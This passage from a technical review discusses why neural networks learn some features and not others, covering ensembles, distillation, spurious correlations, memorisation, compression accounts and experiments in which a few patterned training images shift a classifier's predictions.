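| Ensemble | at most 0.01μ | at most 0.2% |
| Single network distilled from the ensemble | at most 0.01μ | at most 0.2% |
| Self-distilled network | at most 0.26μ | at most 5.2% |

All four fit the training data perfectly. The bounds are those in the paper's introduction, and its formal statements for the ensemble and the distilled network are tighter, at 0.001μ. The last column is only an illustration, because the theorems assume many classes and a small μ. Their main assumptions are these:

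- There are k classes, where k is very large. Each class has two features, which are perpendicular directions of the same length in the input.
- Each input consists of k² patches. A feature occupies a few patches, and the others hold noise and faint traces of features.
- The training set has about k^1.2 single-view samples in total.
- The network has one hidden layer, small random starting weights, and a smoothed version of the usual activation function. Gradient descent trains it on cross-entropy loss.
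- For self-distillation, the two features of a class must also have nearly the same strength.

These conditions are far from those of an ordinary dataset. With k = 100 classes, k^1.2 is about 250, so each class would have two or three single-view samples. The "missing" feature also remains in each single-view sample at a strength of about k^(−0.01), which is 95% of full strength at 100 classes and falls to a tenth only when k reaches 10^100. Allen-Zhu and Li chose these values to keep the statement simple, and their appendix allows a wider range. Even so, the theorems are better evidence that the mechanism is possible than that it operates in any particular image classifier.

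### Why each network picks one feature

The choice between v₁ and v₂ is a race that depends on the activation function. For small inputs z, the smoothed function is proportional to z⁴, so its slope is proportional to z³. If a is the alignment of a hidden unit with a feature (how strongly the unit responds to it), then early in training

da/dt ∝ a³.

A unit that already responds slightly to a feature therefore learns it much faster. Suppose the best alignment with v₁ starts at 0.010 and the best alignment with v₂ starts at 0.009. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.021. Even if the second had started at 0.0099, it would have reached only 0.07. By then v₁ fits most of the class, and learning almost stops.

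Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a lottery drawn when the starting weights are chosen. They prove that in nearly every class the network learns the winning feature and not the other. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022) contains a similar proof for standard training. Its proposed remedy is to train on averages of pairs of samples.

The outcome depends on the activation function's slope being small near zero. The ordinary activation function, max(0, z), has the same slope for every positive input, so in this simple calculation both alignments would grow together and the network would learn both features. Similar competition between features can occur in deeper networks because their outputs depend on products of weights from several layers, but the theorem doesn't cover those networks.

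If this account is right, the feature that is slower to learn is missing from the hidden layer as well as from the output, so retraining the last layer could not recover it. This is the clearest difference between the theory and the view that networks learn the other features but give them too little weight.

### How ensembles and soft labels supply the missing feature

If each network learns one of two equally good features at random, all L networks in an ensemble learn the same one for a fraction 2^(1−L) of the classes. Only those classes still have an error of μ/2, so the ensemble's expected error is μ/2^L. This is μ/4 for two networks and less than 0.01μ for seven. The calculation assumes that one network's correct vote is enough, which is reasonable when the other networks recognise almost nothing in the sample.

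The student in distillation sees the same training images as before, and it could already fit all of them. Distillation works because the student is now trained to match the teacher's probabilities. For a class 1 sample with a faint trace of v₄, a teacher ensemble that has learned all four features gives scores in proportion to 2 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2. A student that has learned v₃ but not v₄ can match the 2, but gives 0 for class 2. If we convert these scores directly to probabilities, the teacher assigns 13.0% to class 2 and the student 11.9%. The student can close this gap by learning v₄.

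This difference wouldn't matter with hard labels, because the student is already right and can lower the loss by becoming more confident in class 1, without using v₄. With soft labels, the loss keeps a gradient until the student reproduces the teacher's 13.0%, which it can do only by responding to v₄ when it appears. More samples also push the network towards v₄. Hard labels provide only the 10% of class 2 samples that lack v₃, while soft labels add about half of the class 1 samples, because these contain the trace.

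Self-distillation works the same way on a smaller scale. The student learns one feature per class by itself and also learns the teacher's feature, which is different in about half of the classes. It therefore has both features in those classes and an error of μ/4, the same as an ensemble of two networks.

### Experiments on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained ten networks of each type, averaged their outputs, and distilled the average into a new network. They also trained the ten networks jointly as one large network, to check whether size alone explained the gain.

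| Network | Single | Ensemble | Trained jointly | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% | 83.81% | 83.56% |

(ResNet-28-2 and ResNet-28-10 are 28-layer networks, two and ten times the standard width. Memory limits allowed only four copies of the widest network in the joint training.)

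Size does not explain the gain, since joint training gave lower accuracy than a single network in the first two rows. Models that only reweight features fixed at the start behaved differently. In one such model, joint training reached 41.47% and the ensemble 38.32%, while distillation left accuracy at about the level of a single model. So the advantage of separate training seems to depend on the networks learning their own features.

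The individual networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points for ResNet-34, as expected if each missed a different but equally large set of features. Ensembles also gave almost no benefit on artificial data that was drawn from bell-shaped distributions and had no separate views.

The measured numbers match the theorem less closely. Under the theorem, distillation should recover essentially all of the ensemble's advantage, but it recovered 40% for ResNet-34, 56% for ResNet-28-2 and 72% for ResNet-28-10. If distilled networks had learned every feature, averaging ten of them should add nothing, but for ResNet-34 it added about 2 points, compared with 5.2 for the original networks. The ensemble also removed only 18% of the single network's errors, so most errors on CIFAR-100 must have a cause other than features that some networks happened to miss.

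A further experiment tested whether real images contain several sufficient features. A network's lower layers turn an image into many channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs. Allen-Zhu and Li froze these layers in a trained network and trained new upper layers on fewer channels. In one version, they split the channels into eight parts and gave each of eight networks a different part. In the other, they averaged the channels in groups of eight and gave all eight networks the result.

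| Network | Input to the upper layers | Single network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | all 64 channels | 76.12% | 79.63% |
| | one eighth of them | 69.21% | 78.20% |
| | averaged in groups of eight | 68.85% | 72.90% |
| ResNet-28-10 | all 320 channels | 80.76% | 83.10% |
| | one eighth of them | 79.02% | 83.53% |
| | averaged in groups of eight | 79.38% | 82.19% |

The wide network lost less than 2 points with only 40 of its 320 channels, which is good evidence that different channels carry overlapping information about the label. Allen-Zhu and Li also stress that ensembles lose little accuracy even when the single networks lose more. However, when each of the eight networks receives a separate part of the channels, the ensemble still has access to all of them. When all eight received the same averaged channels, the ensemble of narrow networks lost 6.7 points, almost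 as much as the single networks.

### Evidence against the multi-view account

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, found that networks classified images with few active features correctly more often than images with many, whereas the theory implies that images with fewer features of their class should be harder to classify. They trained 20 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, and took the 50 strongest directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer as its features. They matched features across networks by correlation, which gave 680 groups, and counted how many were active in each test image. The images with the most features included unusual objects and rare viewpoints.

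They suggest instead that an image contains either a few common features or many rare ones, and that networks learn features according to how often they occur. In their data, features that occurred in more images were learned by more networks. But their count of the features in each image may not measure what Allen-Zhu and Li mean by views. It appears to include any active feature, whichever class it indicates, so an image that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog would have a high count and also be hard to classify. Their result is a strong objection to the assumption that natural images resemble the two-class example, but a weaker one to the claim that each network learns only some of the useful features.

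In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the student becomes the teacher of a new student. If each student adds its own features to those it copies, accuracy should rise with each round. They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two types of network, with and without heavy data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), and with three weights on the hard labels. The table shows the runs with the lowest weight.

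| Network | First teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16 | 94.39% | 94.45% | 94.25% | 94.25% |
| VGG16, augmented | 96.19% | 96.36% | 96.33% | 96.29% |

The first round of self-distillation improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings, but only two settings improved in all three rounds. Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view theory may not fully explain self-distillation.

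The test is less decisive than it looks, because the theory predicts small gains in the later rounds. With two features per class, the error falls from μ/2 to μ/4, then μ/8, then μ/16. If the first round adds 0.23 points, as it did for ResNet-18 without augmentation, the second should add about 0.12 and the third about 0.06. The standard deviations across three runs were as large as 0.17 points, so gains of this size would be hard to detect. Allen-Zhu and Li also report that repeated self-distillation adds very little. But the theory doesn't predict that accuracy will fall back to the first teacher's level, as it did in the first row.

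Pham and colleagues also distilled ensembles of two to nine networks. Students of larger ensembles were more accurate, as the theory predicts, but students were always less accurate than their teachers. Allen-Zhu and Li's own results show the same shortfall, which is probably the stronger of the two objections.

Pham and colleagues suggest instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, sets of weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the students' minima were flatter than their teachers' after one round, and later rounds brought no consistent further change. Other results fit this explanation less well. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%), but its minimum was slightly less flat by both of their measures. Pham and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a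 method that directly optimizes for flat minima. Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 96.25%, well above any self-distilled student, although the students' minima were flatter. Flatness therefore explains the gains no better than missing features do.

### When one feature is easier to learn

The two features of each class in the theory are equally simple, so the starting weights decide which one the network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li allow one feature to be consistently stronger than the other and prove that the network can still learn the weaker one by chance. The race described above gives a rough estimate of how often this would happen. With the fourth-power activation, a feature of strength s has an advantage of s² over a feature of strength 1. If 100 hidden units compete for each class and one feature is 20% stronger, the network learns the weaker one in roughly 6%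 of runs. An ensemble of ten networks would then have a slightly less than even chance of including one that learned the weaker feature. If one feature is twice as strong, the network almost never learns the weaker one.

A large difference in simplicity should have the same effect, since a network takes much longer to learn a feature with a complicated decision rule. Every network would then learn the simple feature and memorise the samples that lack it, so averaging the networks would not help. This is consistent with the failure of Shah and colleagues' ensembles on data with one linear feature.

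Differences in how often features appear also affect what a network learns. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) reports an experiment with 15-pixel inputs in which the informative signal occupies one pixel, so each position counts as a separate view. Adding samples with the signal at one position could make a small convolutional network less accurate overall, even though the original balanced samples were still in the training set.

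Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers*, studied unequal features in real data. They trained a network to identify which of 309 kinds of sound occurs in each video clip from the VGGSound dataset. One part of the network processes the audio, another processes the images, and a linear layer combines the two. The audio predicts the label much better than the images do. After training both parts jointly, the researchers froze each one and refitted a linear classifier on its activations alone.

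| Training | From images alone | From audio alone | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part trained separately | 23.78% | 46% | – |
| Joint training | 15.86% | 43.48% | 49.46% |
| Joint, with distillation for audio only | 8.96% | 46.28% | 48.84% |
| Joint, with distillation for images only | 24.5% | 40.76% | 49.55% |
| Joint, with distillation for both | 24.84% | 46.66% | 53.46% |

The jointly trained network fitted 99.9% of its training data, but its image part had learned much less than the same part trained alone. Refitting the linear layer did not close the gap, so too little weight on the images cannot fully explain it. Strengthening the audio part reduced the image part's accuracy further, from 15.86% to 8.96%, as one would expect if the easier feature removes the need for the harder one. But 15.86% is far above the 0.3% expected from guessing, so the jointly trained network did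 learn something from the images, unless an untrained image part would have scored nearly as well.

Du and colleagues restored the image features by training each teacher on one kind of input and having the student match the teachers' internal activations instead of their output probabilities. Self-distillation from a jointly trained network gave 49.86%, which is within the noise of the original 49.46%, because that teacher had also learned little from the images. Distillation can supply a missing feature only if the teacher has learned it, so when one feature is much easier to learn, the experimenter may have to remove it from the teacher's training data.

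Du and colleagues also tried discarding the output of either the audio or the image part at random during training, with probability 1/3, so that each kind of input was available only part of the time. This raised accuracy to 51.37%, a gain about half as large as the one from distilling both parts.

They argue informally, without a proof, that these results follow from Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem if nearly all single-view samples contain only the stronger feature. Images were also the less predictive input, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of simplicity. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the multi-view model to adversarial training. It raises the share of single-view samples to 40% but keeps the original model's symmetry, with each feature alone in 20% of samples and all features equally strong.

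## How many samples must lack the simple feature before another is learned

The three answers first differ on how a network handles the training samples that the simple feature cannot fit. The network can memorise these samples or learn the core feature from them, and which it does may depend on how many there are.

### A linear example

The following example is this report's own. Every input has a core coordinate equal to αy, where the label y is +1 or −1. Most inputs also have a spurious coordinate equal to βy, but in n samples that coordinate is 0. Each of these n samples has a private noise coordinate of size N, which is 0 in every other sample, so the model can use it to memorise that sample. A small α makes the core feature hard to use, because the model needs a large weight on it to affect the output much.

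We consider linear models that give every training sample a margin (score times label) of at least 1, and we choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent on cross-entropy loss approaches this model after very long training.

Let m be the part of the margin that the core supplies. That takes a core weight of m/α. In ordinary samples the spurious coordinate supplies the remaining 1 − m, and in each absent sample the private noise has to supply it. The sum of squared weights is therefore

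m²/α² + (1 − m)²/β² + n(1 − m)²/N²,

which is smallest at

m = K/(K + 1/α²), where K = 1/β² + n/N².

A single core weight serves all n samples, but memorisation requires additional weight for each sample, so m rises with n. The table uses α = 0.2 and β = N = 1. Its last column covers a variant in which the spurious coordinate of the n samples has the wrong sign instead of being 0.

| n | m if the feature is absent | m if the feature conflicts |
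|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

On a new sample where the two features disagree, the core feature contributes m and the spurious feature contributes 1 − m in the opposite direction. The model follows the spurious feature when fewer than 24 training samples lack it.

Six conflicting samples have the same effect as 24 absent ones. To memorise a conflicting sample, the noise must cancel the spurious feature's contribution and then replace it, so it has to supply 2(1 − m). This is twice what an absent sample requires, and four times as much once squared. Even at equal accuracy, where there are half as many conflicting samples as there would be absent ones, conflict pushes the model towards the core feature twice as strongly.

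The threshold stays at 24 samples even if a million ordinary samples are added to the dataset, because ordinary samples all impose the same requirement on the weights. The threshold does depend on the size of the private noise, N. If N were 3 instead of 1, memorising would be nine times easier and the threshold would rise to 216.

The example is simpler than real training. The core feature is a ready-made coordinate, whereas a network has to construct a feature such as shape and may not have enough samples to do it. The example also omits the private noise that ordinary samples have in real data. The model classifies every new absent sample correctly because m is always above zero and the weights that memorised other samples don't affect the result. In a real network, those weights could easily outweigh a core contribution of 0.04.

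### Memorising instead of learning

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, ran a similar experiment with gradient descent. They trained a linear model on data with a core feature, a spurious feature that was five times larger and disagreed with the label in 10% of samples, and, in some runs, random noise in each sample. Without the noise, the model learned the spurious feature first, then the core feature, because it had no other way to fit the remaining 10%. With the noise, it memorised the 10% and misclassified new samples in which the spurious feature disagreed with the label.

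They also prove a theorem to this effect for any dataset where more than 50.1% of the n samples agree with the spurious feature. One of its conditions, that the number of noise values per sample, d, is much larger than log n, looks too weak. A linear rule with d random inputs can fit random labels on only about 2d samples, so d must grow in proportion to n for the rule to memorise a fixed share of the dataset as n grows. The linear example is consistent with this, because m approaches 1 as n grows unless N² grows too.

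If memorisation stops the leftover samples from teaching the core feature, a training method that discounts memorisation should help. Bayat and colleagues first train two networks on separate halves of the data, so that each sample gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. They then train the final network with a loss that is higher on samples where this prediction was wrong. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5% on celebrity photographs and from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds, with no spurious-feature labels in the training set. The conflicting samples therefore contained enough information to greatly reduce the networks' reliance on the spurious feature, but ordinary training had not made full use of it.

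Conflicting samples can also affect which feature comes first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove for linearised networks that the spurious feature dominates early in training if

S(1 − 2λ) > C,

where S and C are the strengths of the spurious and core features and λ is the share of conflicting samples. If the spurious feature is five times as strong, it comes first unless more than 40% of samples conflict. At the shares common in real datasets, then, a network will usually start by getting the conflicting samples wrong, and the outcome depends on how it later fits them.

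### Larger models

A larger model can fit individual samples more easily, which is like increasing N in the linear example, so it should need more leftover samples before it learns the core feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained models of many sizes on the celebrity photographs and Waterbirds, using a loss reweighted to give rare combinations of label and spurious feature more influence.

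On the celebrity photographs, worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60% as the networks grew well past the size needed to fit the training set. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for small models and 42.4% for large ones. Average error nevertheless improved with size. In simulations, increasing model size hurt worst-group performance more when a larger majority of the samples agreed with the spurious feature, and when the spurious feature was less noisy than the core one.

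Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how many samples a model must memorise under each strategy. Suppose a training set has 10,000 samples, of which 500 conflict with the spurious feature, and the core feature is noisy enough to misclassify 10% of the samples. A model that relies on the core feature must memorise 1,000 samples, while one that relies on the spurious feature must memorise only 500. If large models tend towards the solution that requires less memorisation, they will use the spurious feature. A small model cannot memorise either set, so the reweighted loss favours the core feature. Large models neglect the core feature here because it is noisy, rather than weak as in the linear example.

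This account predicts that reweighting will fail in a large model, because multiplying the loss on some samples changes very little once the model fits all of them. Removing majority samples does change how many samples the model must memorise. With all 500 conflicting samples and only 500 of the others, a model that relies on the core feature must memorise about 100 samples, while one that relies on the spurious feature must still memorise 500. Sagawa and colleagues found that large models trained on such a reduced dataset had low worst-group error. Fazla and Hashemi similarly report that training on a carefully selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over training on the full dataset.

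Later work limits the claim that size is harmful. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of different depths and widths on an ordinary loss without reweighting, and found that larger networks were never worse on the worst group. With pretraining, larger networks were better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. A 152-layer network had about 18% less worst-group error on Waterbirds than an 18-layer one. Without pretraining, size made little difference. Sagawa and colleagues also found that with an ordinary loss the worst group does badly at any size. A small model beats a large one only when reweighting encourages the use of the core feature. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that the effect of size depends heavily on whether the training data contain equal numbers of each label.

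The effect of network size also depends on why the core feature is hard to learn. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained small networks on points in a plane and varied how many samples broke the spurious correlation. When the core feature needed a complicated boundary but allowed perfect accuracy, larger networks relied less on the spurious feature. When the classes overlapped, so that no boundary based on the core feature could fit every sample, larger networks relied on the spurious feature more, especially if few samples broke the correlation. The memorisation account predicts this second result for a noisy core feature. In the first case, a larger network can fit the complicated boundary more easily, which seems to outweigh its greater ability to memorise.

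### The cost of describing a rule

Neither the linear example nor the memorisation account says how many samples a network needs before it learns a complex feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict this number. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a dataset, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting labels, then the additional information that the receiver needs to recover the labels exactly. For N samples, the expected total is

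L(rule) + N × average of −log₂ P(correct label),

where L(rule) is the length of the rule in bits and P is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. A simple, inaccurate rule is cheap to send but adds a cost for every sample. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network uses the features of whichever rule gives the smallest total, so it should move from simple features to more accurate ones as the dataset grows.

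Suppose the simple rule takes 20 bits to describe and the complex rule, which is always right, takes 500. If 10% of samples lack the simple feature, a sender using the simple rule must send one bit for the label of each of those samples, an average of 0.1 bit per sample. The complex rule takes 480 more bits to describe, so it gives the shorter total message once there are more than 480/0.1 = 4,800 samples.

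If the simple feature instead conflicts with the label in 5% of samples, its accuracy is the same, but the average cost is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bit.

The switch then comes at about 1,680 samples. Conflict requires a longer message because the receiver can see which samples lack the feature but not which have a misleading one, so the sender has to identify those. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares.

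| Samples that the simple feature cannot fit | Dataset size at the switch | Number of such samples at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 20% absent | 2,400 | 480 |
| 10% absent | 4,800 | 480 |
| 1% absent | 48,000 | 480 |
| 10% conflicting | about 1,020 | about 102 |
| 5% conflicting | about 1,680 | about 84 |
| 1% conflicting | about 5,940 | about 59 |

As in the linear example, whether the model learns another feature depends on the number of samples that lack the simple feature, not on their share of the dataset. Each conflicting sample has a larger effect when such samples are rare, because it is then more unexpected.

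Nobody can write down the shortest description of a neural network's rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate its length from how quickly a network learns it. They train a network on the first few samples, measure its loss on the next block, retrain it on all the samples so far, and repeat. The estimated length is the total extra loss the networks accumulate before their accuracy levels off, so a complex rule takes many samples to learn. If a network guesses for its first 4,000 samples and then gets everything right, its rule is about 4,000 bits long.

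On this account, the network should learn the core feature once the samples that lack the simple feature are about as numerous as those it would need to learn the core feature from them alone. Shah and colleagues' networks may therefore have failed to learn a slab feature because the simple feature was uninformative in too few samples.

### Testing the predicted switch

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is at least 5. They controlled two other features, the digit's colour and a watermark in the last column of pixels. They trained small fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes, then measured how much the networks relied on each feature by shuffling that feature alone across the test images.

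In their first scenario, the digit's shape is always right and its colour points to the wrong label in 25% of images. The networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on shape when it was large, so more data made them more robust, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a sudden switch, because it compares rules that each use one feature. The actual change was gradual, and networks near the switch used both features.

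In the second scenario, the experimenters flipped 15% of the labels, so shape is right only 85% of the time. Colour is useless on its own because red means a high digit in half the images and a low one in the others. The watermark indicates which meaning applies, but to use it a network must learn 100 random patterns, 50 for each meaning. Together, the watermark and colour predict every label in the training distribution but fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks. The networks relied on shape most when the dataset was of intermediate size. With more data, they switched to the watermark and became less robust.

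An invented example shows how both limits can occur in one dataset. Suppose a 20-bit colour rule is right 75% of the time, a 500-bit shape rule 85% of the time, and a 5,000-bit watermark rule always. Correcting each rule's errors then takes 0.811, 0.610 and 0 bits per sample, in addition to the length of the rule. The colour rule gives the smallest total below about 2,400 samples, the shape rule from there to about 7,400, and the watermark rule above that. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression, a trade-off between reliance on spurious correlations and test loss. A spurious feature can improve predictions as long as new data resemble the training data, so having enough data does not lead a learner to avoid it.

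Across many versions of the two scenarios, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Noise in the colour made the networks switch to shape earlier, and a larger set of watermark patterns made them switch to the watermark later. These results are good evidence that the trade-off between complexity and accuracy governs these networks. However, Marty and colleagues measured the length of each rule on networks of the same kind, so the theory predicts one set of training results from another rather than deriving the number of samples from first principles.

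They also stopped training when the networks stopped improving, which left less opportunity to memorise. A network trained until it fits every sample, like those of Shah and colleagues, might switch features only when more samples lack the simple one, or not at all. The theory allows for memorisation by letting a label be sent outright, and it counts all the bits this takes. A large network may be able to memorise labels more easily than that count implies.

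Marty and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that pretraining should make the switch happen earlier, because a pretrained network has already learned much of the core rule. This would explain why networks can learn to recognise waterbirds from a few hundred conflicting images after pretraining but not from random weights.

### Changing the share of conflicting samples

The most direct evidence comes from retraining models while varying the share of samples in which the simple feature is absent or conflicts with the label. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) did this on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset by adding a shortcut feature and varying its correlation with the label.

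| Correlation of the shortcut with the label | Accuracy on clean images | Reliance on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 10.2% | 1.0 |

At a correlation of 1.0, accuracy on clean images is at chance, as it would be if the network used only the shortcut. Lowering the correlation slightly raises accuracy to 58.5%. This is strong evidence against the view that networks use only the simplest available feature, at least when the shortcut conflicts with the label in some samples and the other features are no harder than those in CIFAR-10. The network still relies on the shortcut to some extent at every correlation tested, including 0.5. The experiment did not test whether information about the objects could be decoded from the network, so the network may have learned something about them even at a correlation of 1.0.

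The result depended on the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a correlation of 0.95 and a weak penalty, the weights kept growing and the network continued to rely on the shortcut. With an intermediate penalty, the weights grew and then shrank, and accuracy on clean images peaked at about 58%. A strong penalty interfered with learning altogether. The linear example suggests that the intermediate penalty helped because penalising squared weights discourages memorising samples one by one.

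Far fewer samples are enough when the core feature is simple. In Sreekumar and Boddeti's easiest task, a straight line can separate the classes using either feature. Ordinary training was robust to the spurious correlation until about 99% of the samples carried it, and even at 99%, accuracy dropped by less than 1% in their tests with clusters of different shapes. When the core feature needed a complicated boundary, reliance on the spurious feature fell more gradually as they added samples that broke the correlation. Both results fit the compression account, in which a model needs more such samples before it learns a longer core rule.

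Chou and Hoang (2026) found the opposite effect in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on lists of five whole numbers. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. They trained 30 networks of each kind on 16,384 lists and counted how many reached 100% accuracy on new conflicting lists at any check during training.

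| Conflicting samples | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 30% | 7% | 43% |
| 10% | 0% | 77% |

Having fewer conflicting samples made the smaller network rely more on the shortcut, as expected, but made the larger network more likely to learn the sum. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the shortcut fits most samples, the conflicting ones dominate the gradient and force the network to reorganise. When 10% of samples conflicted with the shortcut, their gradient was about 17 times as large as that from the other samples. But it was also about 9 times as large in the one-layer network, which never learned the sum, so a dominant gradient cannot be enough on its own. Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

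The task itself may explain more of the result. If odd counts as −1 and even as +1, the label equals the value for the largest number multiplied by the value for the sum of the other four. The shortcut is therefore part of the core feature. A network that has learned the shortcut only needs to learn when to flip its prediction, much as each term of a staircase function helps a network learn the next. At 50% conflict, the largest number alone does not help predict the label, so the network has to learn the whole core feature at once.

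A version with three classes supports this reading. The label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, the shortcut is the same remainder for the first number alone, and the two agree a third of the time by chance. The two-layer, two-head network learned the rule in 93% of runs when the shortcut and label agreed in 15% of samples, in 90% when they agreed in half, and in none when they agreed in 33%. The first number helps predict the label only in the first two cases. Making conflicting samples rarer is unlikely to help when the spurious feature is not part of the real one, as with a lake behind a bird.

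Success in these experiments could also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on the weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer networks reached 100% accuracy at 10% conflict, but 15 of them later fell back to an accuracy almost as low as that of a network that uses the shortcut.

### Absent and conflicting samples compared

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same network to compare samples that lack the simple feature with samples where it conflicts with the label. They trained the network on CIFAR-10 with a faint square in the corner of every automobile picture. Adding the square to pictures of other things then changed 33.5% of the network's predictions, up from 1.2% before it was trained on the square.

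They continued training with a small number of extra images. Half were automobiles without the square, which is the simple feature. The other half showed other objects, either with the square, which makes them conflicting samples, or without it. Both versions used the same pictures and labels. A third group of networks received random images instead. The table shows the fall in the share of predictions that the square could change.

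| Extra images | Conflicting samples included | Same images, no square | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.7 points | 8.8 points | 8.4 points |
| 50 | 23.4 points | 8.7 points | 9.2 points |
| 200 | 27.7 points | 7.8 points | 8.1 points |

About 25 conflicting images, half of the 50, were enough to remove most of the reliance on the square. Extra automobile images without the square did no better than random images, and increasing the total from 10 to 200 didn't help further. The fall of about 8 points in those columns probably comes from the additional training, which also included 5,000 other images in each pass.

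The greater benefit from conflicting samples is consistent with both the linear example and the compression account, although both also predict some benefit from samples that lack the simple feature. This network had learned to recognise automobiles before the square appeared, so it only had to stop using the square, not discover another feature. The comparison therefore does not show that samples without the simple feature are useless when a network learns from scratch.

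## How few samples must carry a spurious feature before it is learned

Yang and colleagues found that networks often learn a spurious feature even when it is rare, in some cases from one to three images. This happens even when the core feature fits almost every sample, so that the network has little need for the spurious one.

### Patterns in a handful of images

They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which have 60,000 training images each, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. In each dataset they chose one class, such as the digit 0, and added the same pattern to some of its training images, from 0 to 5,000 on the first two datasets and from 0 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10. No image of another class had the pattern, so every image with it had the same label. They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network,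 on CIFAR-10.

Three of the seven patterns are small marks of increasing strength. Another three add random noise to the whole image. The noise is the same for every image, and each pixel's value is drawn between 0 and a maximum of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the pattern. The seventh resembles the digit 1 and is used to test whether a network would link the core feature of one class to another class.

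The spurious score is the share of test images on which the pattern raises the probability of the chosen class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, this score rose significantly when the number of training examples with the pattern increased from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both classes tested. Sometimes one image in 60,000 was enough. The networks also learned to link the pattern resembling a 1 to the digit 0.

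Scores were generally lower for the small marks, and Yang and colleagues suggest that networks learn dispersed patterns more easily than concentrated ones. But the dispersed noise patterns also change the image more. Measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, the average sizes on CIFAR-10 are 0.84, 2.57 and 4.34 for the small marks and 7.72, 14.54 and 23.20 for the noise patterns. Across all seven patterns, the correlation between size and average score was at least 0.84 on each dataset, so these experiments can't separate the effects of spread and size.

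In a linear model, a training step on one image with a pattern changes the output on other images with that pattern in proportion to the square of the pattern's size. By that measure, one image with the strongest noise pattern has about as much effect as 760 images with the weakest mark.

The type of network mattered too. With fewer than 100 examples, only fully connected networks learned the strongest small mark. Yang and colleagues proposed that networks whose output depends heavily on a few pixels are more susceptible to small patterns, and tested this by blanking out random pixels. The fully connected networks were the least affected, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, although Yang and colleagues took the results as support.

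Size made little difference within one type of network. VGG16, with 134 million weights, was slightly less susceptible than ResNet-20, with 270,000. Yang and colleagues contrast this with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models can rely more on spurious features. The two results need not conflict, because Sagawa and colleagues studied common spurious features and a reweighted loss.

### From a higher probability to a wrong prediction

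The spurious score counts a rise in probability even if the prediction doesn't change. Suppose a network gives a test image log-odds of 7 against the chosen class, so that the class has a probability of about 0.001. The image counts towards the score if the pattern shifts the log-odds towards that class by at least about 4.8, but the prediction changes only if the shift exceeds 7.

Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to every test image outside the chosen class. Adding it lowered accuracy even for networks that had never seen the pattern in training, especially with the strongest noise. Accuracy generally began to fall further when around 10 to 100 training images contained the pattern, which is 0.017% to 0.17% of 60,000 images (the paper states smaller percentages). In some cases it did not, even with a fairly large number of such images. The claim that one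 to three examples are enough therefore applies to predicted probabilities, and changing many predictions usually takes more examples.

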